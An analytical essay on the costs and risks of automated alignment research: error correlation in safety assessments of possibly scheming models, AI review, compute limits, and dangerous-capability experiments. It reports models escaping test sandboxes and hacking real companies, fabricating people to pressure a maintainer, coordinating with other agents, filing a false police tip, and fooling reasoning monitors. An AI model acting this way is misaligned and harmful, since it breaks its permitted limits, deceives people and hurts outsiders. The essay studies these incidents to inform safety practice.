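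A test can also miss ideas that work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes two six-day projects in which the agents tried their most ambitious hypothesis first, on a small dataset, and dropped it within ten hours. Both projects finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. If a weak test like this detected only 20% of the ideas that work, finding one long shot that works would take 250 trials and 13 checks. People seldom recheck negative results, so they might never learn which ideas they had missed.

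### How errors get past the checkers

The example assumes that a $3,000 check always gives the right answer. Bowkis and colleagues argue that in alignment it often won't, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. They imagine developers using each generation of agents to help align the next. Before deploying a new model, the developers need an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the model isn't scheming, and this assessment could look convincing but be wrong.

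Their argument starts from two familiar problems. Researchers can measure a model's capabilities directly but its alignment only by proxy, and training agents on human approval does not correct the errors that reviewers miss.

Letting agents invent their own metrics would amplify these errors, because a hidden flaw in a metric would affect every project that tried to improve the score. Solutions for very capable systems might also rest on arguments that people can't follow.

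The errors are also correlated, because agents share weights and training data, human reviewers share biases, and research projects share methods and assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each suggest a model isn't scheming but all depend on the same theory of how models behave.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 50% chance of scheming. If it isn't scheming, it passes every test, and if it is, it has a 50% chance of passing each one. After ten independent passes, the chance that it is scheming falls to 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten tests share a flaw that lets any scheming model pass, the chance that it is scheming falls only to about 9%, and a thousand more tests with the same flaw would hardly lower it.

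Finally, the correlation is hard to see because agents can produce far more papers than people can compare. A group of papers can also depend on one another in ways that comparing any two of them would not reveal. Developers could ask an agent to pick the few papers that matter most, but then they would have to trust its choice.

The argument shows that this could happen, but not how often. Human research has most of the same problems, and the claim that agents' errors will be harder to find rests mainly on reasoning. The evidence for correlation is better, since repeated runs by the same kind of agent have produced much the same ideas. Bowkis and colleagues also accept that misalignment in today's models is often easy to catch, because their intentions appear in their reasoning or their behavior is obviously deceptive. They worry mostly about later models.

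### Are long shots harder to check?

Even with the same reviewers, an accepted long shot is less likely to be true than an accepted incremental result, because long shots have lower odds to begin with. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of the false positives in the first example and never reject a true result. Then 99% of the incremental results they accept would be true, but only 62% of the long shots.

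The problem of proxies depends more on how hard a bet is to evaluate than on how unlikely it is to succeed, since some long shots have a clear score. A theory of how to control a superhuman system has no clear score, and nobody can test it on the system it is meant for.

However, the risk of correlated errors is also a reason to want more long shots. Ten lines of evidence that start from unrelated ideas are less likely to share a mistaken assumption than ten versions of one method. Developers who need a trustworthy safety assessment therefore have a reason to support unusual agendas even if none leads to a breakthrough. The benefit will be smaller if copies of one model do all the research, since they may have the same blind spots whatever idea they start from.

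Long shots also produce fewer positive results to check, 65 per thousand trials compared with 425 for incremental ideas. The difficulty is that few of the 65 are true.

### Cheaper ways to check

Some precautions, such as hidden test data, take almost no effort. Writing down the method and the standard for success before a run stops an agent from choosing the most flattering analysis later. A complete log of failures shows whether a good result came from the only attempt or was the best of 150. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* points out that without such logs, a developer can submit many AI-written papers to a conference and report only the accepted ones. None of these precautions helps if the test measures the wrong thing.

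Agents can also repeat one another's experiments. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave four agents 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a large AI conference, and asked them to reproduce one central result from each. They fixed the result, the standard for success and the computing budget in advance. When a paper's authors had released their code, data and trained model, the best agent reproduced 41% of the results. The best rate was 27% for papers without a trained model and 15% for papers without code. None of the agents used the strongest models available, so these rates are probably lower than the best agents could achieve now.

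At such rates, a success is much more informative than a failure. Suppose an agent reproduces 41% of true results and 2% of false ones. If it reproduces a long shot's positive result, the chance that the result is true rises from 25% to 87%. If it fails, the chance falls only to 17%.

An agent that reruns the original code may also repeat the original mistake. Rewriting the method from the paper's description would expose more mistakes, but agents are worst at that. A long shot that passes two independent tests like the one in the first example is true 84% of the time. If half of the false positives pass the second test because the second agent makes the same mistake as the first, that falls to 34%.

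Large replication projects are already possible. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* invited people to use coding agents to check papers from the International Conference on Machine Learning, and to publish their logs. According to Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 people examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one false or contested claim in 23%. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, so someone who understands those papers still has to work out which results are right.

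Agents may get better at replication with practice. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes an agent built for replication and 310 tasks, each of which is to recreate a figure from a paper without seeing the original. Checking results may also become better for researchers' careers. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* announces an official conference track for reproducibility, which includes replications done with AI.

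### How well AI reviewers work

AI review is cheap enough to use on every result. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) used AI to review all 22,977 papers that reached full review at the AAAI-26 AI conference, in less than a day and for under $1 each. They also planted 783 errors in published papers to test the system, which caught 64%, compared with 43% for a model given a single prompt. It did best on errors of correctness (76%) and worst on errors about a paper's significance (45%).

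Authors and reviewers also saw this weakness. In written comments, they complained most often that the system judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. Of the reviewers and senior committee members who answered the survey, 47% agreed that the AI had raised concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught.

Later systems found more errors. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers and tested 12 AI reviewers. The best caught 71% of the errors in astrophysics papers and 81% in machine learning papers. Results varied widely by model, with three leading models catching between 12% and 60% of the astrophysics errors when given the same one-sentence request. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the objections to the original papers were clearly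 false, though objections to the mathematics were much less reliable.

Human reviewers can do far worse. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) mentions an experiment at a major conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw. The rates aren't directly comparable because the flaws differed between these experiments, but ordinary peer review is clearly not a high standard.

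AI review could therefore save checkers a lot of time. If it removed 70% of the false positives from long shots and 10% of the true positives, the share of true results would rise from 25% to about 49%. People would then have to check about two results per true discovery instead of four.

There are two reasons to expect less than that for long shots. First, planted errors haven't already survived a review, whereas an agent that revises its work until an AI reviewer stops objecting will leave the errors that the reviewer can't detect. Second, *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports that AI review systems, including its own, often struggle with deliberate manipulation.

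AI reviewers also seem to do better on familiar literature. In machine learning, three of the systems that Zubeldia and colleagues tested caught 58–60% of the errors in how papers described earlier work. In astrophysics, the same three caught at most 27%, while a system that had to retrieve and read the cited papers caught 47%. An alignment idea borrowed from an unfamiliar field is probably closer to the astrophysics case, so its AI reviewers should have to read the sources.

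Zubeldia and colleagues didn't test whether AI reviewers notice missing controls or judge novelty well. Evidence on their overall judgement is less encouraging. In *MLReplicate* (2026), an automated review accepted 10 of 37 AI-written papers, although human reviewers found invented results and faulty methods in the work of every system tested. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a study in which the share of AI-written papers judged comparable to human ones ranged from 14% to 82%, depending on which model judged them. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found that AI reviewers missed errors, gave inflated scores and described figures they had never received.

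The reviews in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* were better. They contained many of the criticisms that human experts later made, but mixed the most serious ones with minor complaints. Both papers they covered were bad, so nobody could tell whether the reviewers recognised quality or would have rejected anything. This matters for long shots because a reviewer that rejects everything will also reject the rare success.

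### Which questions need a large model

Computing power matters because a long shot needs 25 times as many trials per true discovery as an incremental idea. How much it matters depends on the size of the model that can answer the question:

| Example of a question | What it takes to test | Who can run the test |
|---|---|---|
| Does a training method reduce sycophancy on a known benchmark? | A small model, for minutes or hours | Anyone who can rent a graphics processor |
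| Does the improvement survive extensive further training? | A long training run | Well-funded groups |
| Does the method work on a company's strongest model? | Training a frontier model | Mainly the company |
| Will it work on a superhuman model? | No safe direct test yet | Nobody |

Small experiments cost very little. In one of the two six-day projects, an agent repeated a finding about models' personalities on models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using about seven hours of processor time per run. At $2 an hour, the price Salunkhe and colleagues use for an H100 processor, each run costs $14. The 62.5 trials needed for a true long shot would cost $875, while the four checks would cost about $12,000, so for questions like this, checking is what limits the number of long shots.

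If every trial needed a $100,000 run on a large model, the same 62.5 trials would cost $6.25 million. A sensible team would try the ideas on small models first and use the large one only for those that passed. It would then need about four large runs for each true long shot and one for each true incremental idea, so the large runs would become part of the checking cost.

This works only if results on small models predict results on large ones, and one of the best weak-to-strong methods made no clear difference when researchers tried it on a larger model. Researchers could also abandon a method after it fails a small-scale test, even though it would have worked on a larger model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI training efficiency has improved by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 for the largest,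 so some ideas evidently work better at scale.

### Does computing power limit automated research?

Published estimates cover AI companies' research in general, so they are only an indirect guide to alignment. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution, σ, from how four companies adjusted their mix of computing power and labour as prices changed between 2014 and 2024. σ is roughly the percentage by which companies raise their ratio of computing power to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to computing power. Plentiful labour can make up for scarce computing power if σ is above 1, but if σ is close to zero, extra labour achieves almost nothing without more computing power.

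Whitfill and Wu got both answers. Counting raw computing power, they estimated σ at 2.58. Counting the number of experiments a company could run near the scale of its largest models, they got a figure that was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They calculated that number as

E = x · K_res / K_train

Here K_res is the computing power used for research, K_train is the amount used to train the company's models, and x is the gain from learning from smaller experiments. If an experiment a thousandth of the size is just as informative, x is 1,000. In alignment, x probably varies a lot between agendas. It may be large for known failures with good benchmarks and close to 1 for questions about what only the strongest models can do.

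The data are too poor to settle which answer is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu assume that companies always use a third as much computing power for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, with 90% of its research and development computing going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. They call the evidence on substitution inconclusive.

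Small differences in σ can matter enormously. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a forum post that disputes the bottleneck argument, discusses a common formula in which unlimited AI researchers with fixed computing power would speed up progress about 30 times. If the two inputs have equal weight and each starts at 1, the formula is

R = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

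If ρ is negative and labour grows without limit while computing power stays fixed at 1, research output approaches 0.5^(1/ρ). This limit is 32 if the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power (σ) is 0.83, but only 2 if σ is 0.5. Even the lower limit would leave room for many more long shots on small models, because one large training run uses as much computing power as a great many small ones.

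For now, agents often fail with much of their computing budget unused. In the *RECLAIM* experiments, failed attempts used an average of 29% of their budget. Of 48 attempts with the largest budget, 96 hours on an H100, only one succeeded, and together they used 6.2% of the time available. Bigger budgets would have made little difference to agents that stopped so early.

Outside researchers have enough computing power for the smallest questions. Hugging Face offered $20 of credit to each of the first 750 people who asked, which would buy about ten hours on an H100 at $2 an hour. Outsiders can also pay to query many frontier models, but companies eventually withdraw old versions, after which outsiders can't repeat their experiments exactly. Companies also keep the weights of their strongest models private, so an outsider whose long shot succeeds on a small public model may have to persuade a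 company to run the decisive test. If the first example is a fair guide, three out of four such requests would be for ideas that don't work.

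## Whether dangerous experiments become cheaper and more frequent too

When a speculative experiment fails, researchers usually lose only time and money, but some alignment experiments can also hurt people who have nothing to do with them. A dangerous-capability experiment tests for, draws out or creates an ability or tendency in an AI system that could cause serious harm. If agents make these experiments cheaper too, researchers will probably run more of them, and what they pay won't reflect the risk to everyone else.

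### What the experiments cost now

Developers test finished models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. A common test of hacking skill is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The model works alone and a program can check the answer, so an extra run takes almost no human labour. It still takes computing power, and somebody has to build the network, seal it off and watch what the model does there.

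These tests have become very frequent. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company started with 40 challenges in February 2025 and added more benchmarks as its models improved. In July 2026, it reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. One count doesn't give a growth rate, but people could hardly have supervised each run individually.

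Other experiments use a model without its safeguards, to find out what it could do if somebody bypassed them. A developer can switch off its classifiers, the programs that block dangerous requests and answers, at almost no cost. It can also use a "helpful-only" version that lacks the usual safety training. Outsiders need the developer's permission for either, and have to show that they can keep the model secure. If a model's weights are public, though, anyone with some skill can train it to stop refusing, and agents now supply much of that skill. Nobody knows how often people do this, because they don't have to report it.

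Small model organisms are also cheap to make. In the August study of automated alignment researchers, agents trained small models for about 30 minutes at a time to remove bad traits, and adding a bad trait shouldn't take much longer. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues had Claude try to write training data that would pass a safety screen but still make a small research model misaligned. Claude succeeded when given enough attempts.

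A large model organism still needs a company's weights and processors. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes one the size of its Opus models, which researchers trained on 80 real training environments where models could earn rewards by cheating. The model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other companies, and it gave advice on building bioweapons when a grader rewarded this. A second language model simulated the results of all its actions, so the attacks had no real targets. Anthropic already had the flawed environments from checking its own training runs, which probably made the experiment much cheaper. There doesn't seem to be a count of the model organisms researchers train each year.

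AI agents can also do dangerous research. Cybersecurity research takes place almost entirely on computers, so agents can cut most of its cost. In biology, they can read the literature, design experiments and analyse the results, but somebody still has to obtain materials, run a laboratory and follow its safety rules. Cheaper computation doesn't necessarily lead to more laboratory work. When AlphaFold2 made predicted protein structures free, the number of new structures determined by experiment barely changed. Automated laboratories that take orders from anyone would make laboratory work less of a barrier.

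The evidence on how often people attempt dangerous experiments is indirect. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists cyber operations and biological misuse among seven kinds of harmful activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Those cases show that some people want AI's help with such activity, but not how often they seek it, because Anthropic can't count the cases it misses.

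In all four kinds of experiment, one more run now takes less labour, but containing the model costs as much as before, or more if the model is better at escaping.

### Tests that reached real people and companies

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its records and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. It found a fourth in August. All four happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. Claude had been told it had no internet access, but the test environments were misconfigured and gave it access.

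In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used that company's login details to continue its attack. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application before it concluded that the target was real and stopped.

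Anthropic at first described these incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) revises that view, attributing them partly to recklessness and partly to biased reasoning, a tendency to dismiss evidence that the targets were real. Researchers reran Mythos 5 from several points in its record and added clues that it was on the real internet. The model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model may have stopped by luck, since it carried on in most of the reruns.

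The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a higher rate of incidents in a much smaller experiment. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. The testers had switched off the developers' classifiers and given the models internet access so that they could download tools. In ten runs, agents went beyond the task and acted against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

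Nine of the ten runs came from the 43 with Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms, and one came from the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models had 44 runs without any. Together, the published counts give very different rates:

| Runs counted | Runs that went out of bounds | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, Mythos 5 only | 9 of 43 | 1 in 5 |
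| AISI, all seven models | 10 of 122 | 1 in 12 |
| Anthropic's first review of cybersecurity tests | 6 of 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic's wider search of its records | 7 of about 481 million | 1 in 69 million |

The last two rows need some care. The first review missed a group of transcripts that included the fourth incident, so six is too low for the tests as a whole. Adding only the seventh run would still leave out the other transcripts from that group. The wider search took in many ordinary tests and training records in which a model had little chance of attacking anyone. The AISI runs had open internet access and, in some cases, a badly written prompt that made the task look impossible by permitted means. A rate per run therefore means little without knowing what the model could reach and what it had to do.

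CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) report similar cases at Meta and Google. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated AISI's test in simulation and found that models from several providers attacked people on the basis of invalid reasoning, though Mythos 5 did so most.

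Tests unrelated to hacking can also have side effects. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude ran commands on outside servers, got around fees and access limits, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. In the last case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. It came across a police page about an unsolved murder and sent in a false tip. Anthropic considers these cases far less serious than the hacking incidents, with minimal real-world effects. It still cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026).

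In automated alignment research, an experiment can be risky even if the model being studied is probably harmless. For example, the agent that runs a study of flattery in a small model may be one of the strongest models available, with permission to search the web and run code. Each cheap experiment is also a long unsupervised task for that agent.

### How small risks add up

If each run has a probability p of causing harm and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of n runs causes harm is

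1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each run has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harmful result is 9.5% over 10,000 runs and 63% over 100,000. A laboratory that runs ten times as many experiments has to cut the risk of each one to a tenth to keep the expected number of accidents the same.

Searching for a good method works differently, because only the best result counts, as in Weitzman's model. Suppose the quality of methods follows a bell curve. The table compares how good the best method will be on average, in standard deviations above the mean, with what happens to the risk:

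| Runs | Quality of the best method | Expected accidents | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 4.4 | 1 | 63% |

Going from 10,000 runs to 100,000 improves the best method by about half a standard deviation and adds 0.9 expected accidents. The improvement may still be worth having, especially if the best methods are far better than a bell curve implies. But the harm grows in proportion to the number of runs, and the value of the improvement has to keep up with it.

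This limits how many long shots are worth testing, even when the tests are free. Suppose a team wants one success worth 100 units, each test has a 2% chance of finding it, and the team has to decide in advance how many tests to run. Each test also has a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident that does 10,000 units of harm to outsiders, so every test adds 0.1 units of expected harm. The expected gain from adding a test starts at 2 units and shrinks, because the team needs only one success, and it falls below 0.1 after about 150 tests. A team that ignored the harm to outsiders would keep adding free tests long after that.

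The formula assumes that accidents are independent, but the 2026 incidents weren't. Four of Anthropic's runs attacked the same company because they used the same faulty set-up. At AISI, one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents, and later agents found and used its accounts and files.

When accidents share a cause, the chance of having any is lower, but several are more likely to happen together. Suppose that a laboratory spreads 100,000 runs evenly over 100 test environments, that one environment in 1,000 has a serious flaw, and that 1% of the runs in a flawed environment cause harm. The average risk is still 1 in 100,000 per run. The chance of any accident is 9.5%, compared with 63% if the runs failed independently, but a flawed environment would produce about ten accidents. The laboratory could prevent all ten by finding the flaw beforehand, and checking 100 environments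 is much easier than watching 100,000 runs.

Safety checks have to keep pace as experiments get cheaper. In spring 2026, Anthropic was producing new training environments faster than its systems could vet them, and it froze changes for about a month. Reviewers flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could get by cheating. People sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. These environments were for training, and most had nothing to do with dangerous abilities, but they are the clearest example so far of cheap production outpacing safety checks.

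### When any one group can go ahead

Cheap experiments also let more groups run dangerous ones. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why this is a problem even if everybody means well. When several groups each judge whether an action would do more good than harm, some will be too optimistic and some too pessimistic. If any group can act alone, the action happens as long as the most optimistic one approves.

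Suppose publishing a method would be a mistake, and each group has an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding to publish it. With five groups, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. With 50 groups, it is 92%, even if none of them is careless or malicious. To bring the combined chance for 50 groups down to 5%, each group's chance of wrongly publishing would have to fall to 0.1%. If errors in estimating the benefit follow a bell curve, each group would have to raise the estimated benefit it requires before publishing by 1.4 standard deviations.

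Bostrom and colleagues recommend that groups in this position give weight to what the others think, for instance by talking to one another or voting. If five groups voted and went ahead only if a majority agreed, the chance of the mistake would fall from 23% to about 0.1%. But if every group had a veto and a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a good action, the five groups would block it 23% of the time.

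These figures assume that the groups make mistakes independently. Groups with the same training and advisers will tend to agree, and if they agreed completely, the chance would stay at 5% however many there were. That could happen if they all asked the same AI model whether an experiment was safe. This would remove the curse, but if the model wrongly classified a dangerous experiment as safe, all 50 groups would go ahead.

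The unilateralist's curse matters more when one group's action affects everyone. Once a group has published a harmful technique or released the weights of a dangerous model organism, nobody can take it back. A contained experiment that a group keeps to itself is much less of a concern. For many alignment experiments, publishing is therefore more dangerous than running the experiment, and agents make it easier to publish work that no colleague has read.

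### What more testing can find

Running more tests also gives developers a better chance of finding rare harmful behaviour before release. If a model does something harmful in one run out of 1,000, then 100 runs have only a 9.5% chance of showing it, while 3,000 runs have a 95% chance. If nobody finds the behaviour before release and customers give the model a million similar tasks, they can expect about 1,000 harmful results. A developer who runs fewer tests to avoid accidents may only be moving the accidents to its customers, though customers would normally have safeguards that the testers switched off.

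AISI makes this case for its own work, calling what happened in July "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover". The incidents did lead to better tests. Anthropic built simulated versions of them. In its recreation of the hacking challenge, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30%. Anthropic could have learned this safely if it had thought of the test earlier.

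None of the well over 100,000 cybersecurity tests already run had combined mixed signs about whether the network was real or simulated with a task that had no permitted solution. Running the existing tests more often would have increased the risk of an accident without testing that combination. This is an argument for a wider variety of safety tests, including some that look unlikely to find anything, and against using the number of runs as a measure of safety.

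Models might behave worse in a simulation than on a real network if they recognise that it is a simulation, which has been one reason to give them live internet access during tests. In Anthropic's recreation, the models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues think that testers should take bad behaviour in a simulation seriously anyway. They found that Mythos 5 often went ahead with an attack even when it said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm real people. If they are right, testers can learn much of what they need without live access.

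Experiments on small, contained models carry even less risk. A small model that has learned to flatter people or hide a trigger phrase can't break into a company, however often researchers train it. Most of the experiments that automated alignment researchers have run so far were on models like this, so running many more of them needn't add much danger. The danger could still grow if a method for making a small model harmful also works on a large one, or if a strong agent is running the experiment.

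### The dispute over engineered viruses

Biologists have argued about experiments like these for much longer. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters of such gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new abilities, said it would show which mutations to watch for in nature. Critics feared the virus would escape or the published method would help someone make a weapon.

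The two sides also disagreed about the size of the risk. *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. At those rates, ten laboratories working for ten years would have a 1% to 9.5% chance of starting one. *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (Fouchier, 2015) accounted for the specific precautions in Fouchier's own laboratory and concluded that a pandemic would happen far less often than once in 33 billion years. The estimates differ by a factor of at least three million.

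Neither side could settle the matter with data, because serious accidents were rare and laboratories differed. AI researchers already have accidents to count, but the rates in the table above differ even more than the two flu estimates do, depending on which runs one includes. In both fields, a low average is not very reassuring if a few badly set-up laboratories or tests account for most of the risk.

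The comparison fits some AI experiments better than others. Testing a finished model measures a danger that already exists, as a biologist does when studying a virus collected from birds. Training a model organism is closer to gain-of-function research, since it creates something harmful to study it. The possible damage has so far been easier to contain in AI experiments. An escaped flu virus copies itself and cannot be recalled, whereas AISI stopped all its runs within an hour of the first alarm. Stopping them in time depends on the models being unable to copy themselves elsewhere and on somebody noticing the misbehaviour. At AISI it had gone on for up to three days before the alarm.

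The United States responded to the flu dispute mainly by restricting funding. The government stopped paying for some of this research in October 2014, replaced the pause with case-by-case review in December 2017, and announced a new pause in May 2025. This gave it some leverage because public money pays for much virus research. AI companies pay for their own experiments, so a government that wanted to slow them down would need a law or an agreement.

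### What holds these experiments back

Tiered access is the most direct limit on who can run the riskiest tests. Most of Anthropic's customers get models such as Claude Fable 5, which come with cybersecurity safeguards, while selected partners get Claude Mythos 5 without them. Fewer groups can then act alone, which reduces the unilateralist's curse. But the hacking incidents of 2026 all came from developers and the testers they trusted, so giving access only to such groups would not have prevented any of them. Tiered access also can't restrict models whose weights are already public.

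Isolation would have prevented most of these incidents. Anthropic believes that none of its four would have occurred if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as planned. It now expects outside testers to use sealed environments by default, to check before they begin that the model can't get out and that the task has a permitted solution, and to tell the model what it may not do. In the earlier prompts, the model was wrongly told that it had no internet access and was given no limits on where it could look. AISI no longer gives models open internet access by default in its hacking tests, and argues that a test environment has to prevent harm whatever the model does (AISI, 2026). But isolation can fail, as it did when OpenAI's models got out of an environment that was supposed to be sealed.

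Live monitoring is a second barrier. Anthropic now has a classifier that can block an action before the model carries it out, end the task and alert a person. In Anthropic's tests, the new live monitors reliably caught the kinds of behaviour seen in the incidents. Monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards did worse, and would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the monitor also accepted the model's claims that everything was simulated.

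Company policy can stop experiments for a while. After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and stopped some higher-risk training for several weeks. Most of this work has resumed. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused some training and releases, and that neither company is stopping. Each company decides for itself when to restart, and its rivals may be carrying on in the meantime, so these pauses will probably stay short unless an agreement binds everyone.

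Outside review is growing. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, is investigating Anthropic's incidents under an agreement that initially runs eight weeks. Its researchers can read transcripts from well beyond the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with them. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes METR's access to internal systems as equal to an employee's. Reviewers also need protection. An initial scan by METR (2026) found no sign that agents had hacked anyone during its own tests, but in March attackers stole one of its keys to public models and spent a substantial amount of its credit.

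Auditors are about to become more common. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), they agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose auditors before anyone knows exactly what those standards require. All four of Anthropic's hacking incidents began in environments that a supplier had built, and another incident happened at a government institute, so auditors who look only at the companies' own work would miss a lot.

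These precautions put back some of the cost that agents removed, and they add the most per run to experiments with few runs. Suppose sealing and checking a new test environment takes $20,000 of staff time, and each run costs $200. Over 1,000 runs, the precautions add $20 to each. For an unusual experiment with only ten runs, they add $2,000 to each, or ten times the price of the run. A laboratory that follows the new rules therefore has a reason to repeat tests it has already approved and avoid unusual ones, even though the 2026 incidents exposed a gap that only an unusual test would have revealed.

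Sharing secure environments between groups would reduce that cost, much as *Automating AI Safety* suggests for ordinary experiments. Newcomers could then try a strange idea without becoming experts in containment. But a flaw in a shared environment would affect every group that used it. Anthropic's four incidents involved four different models and at least three different challenges, but one supplier had built all the environments.
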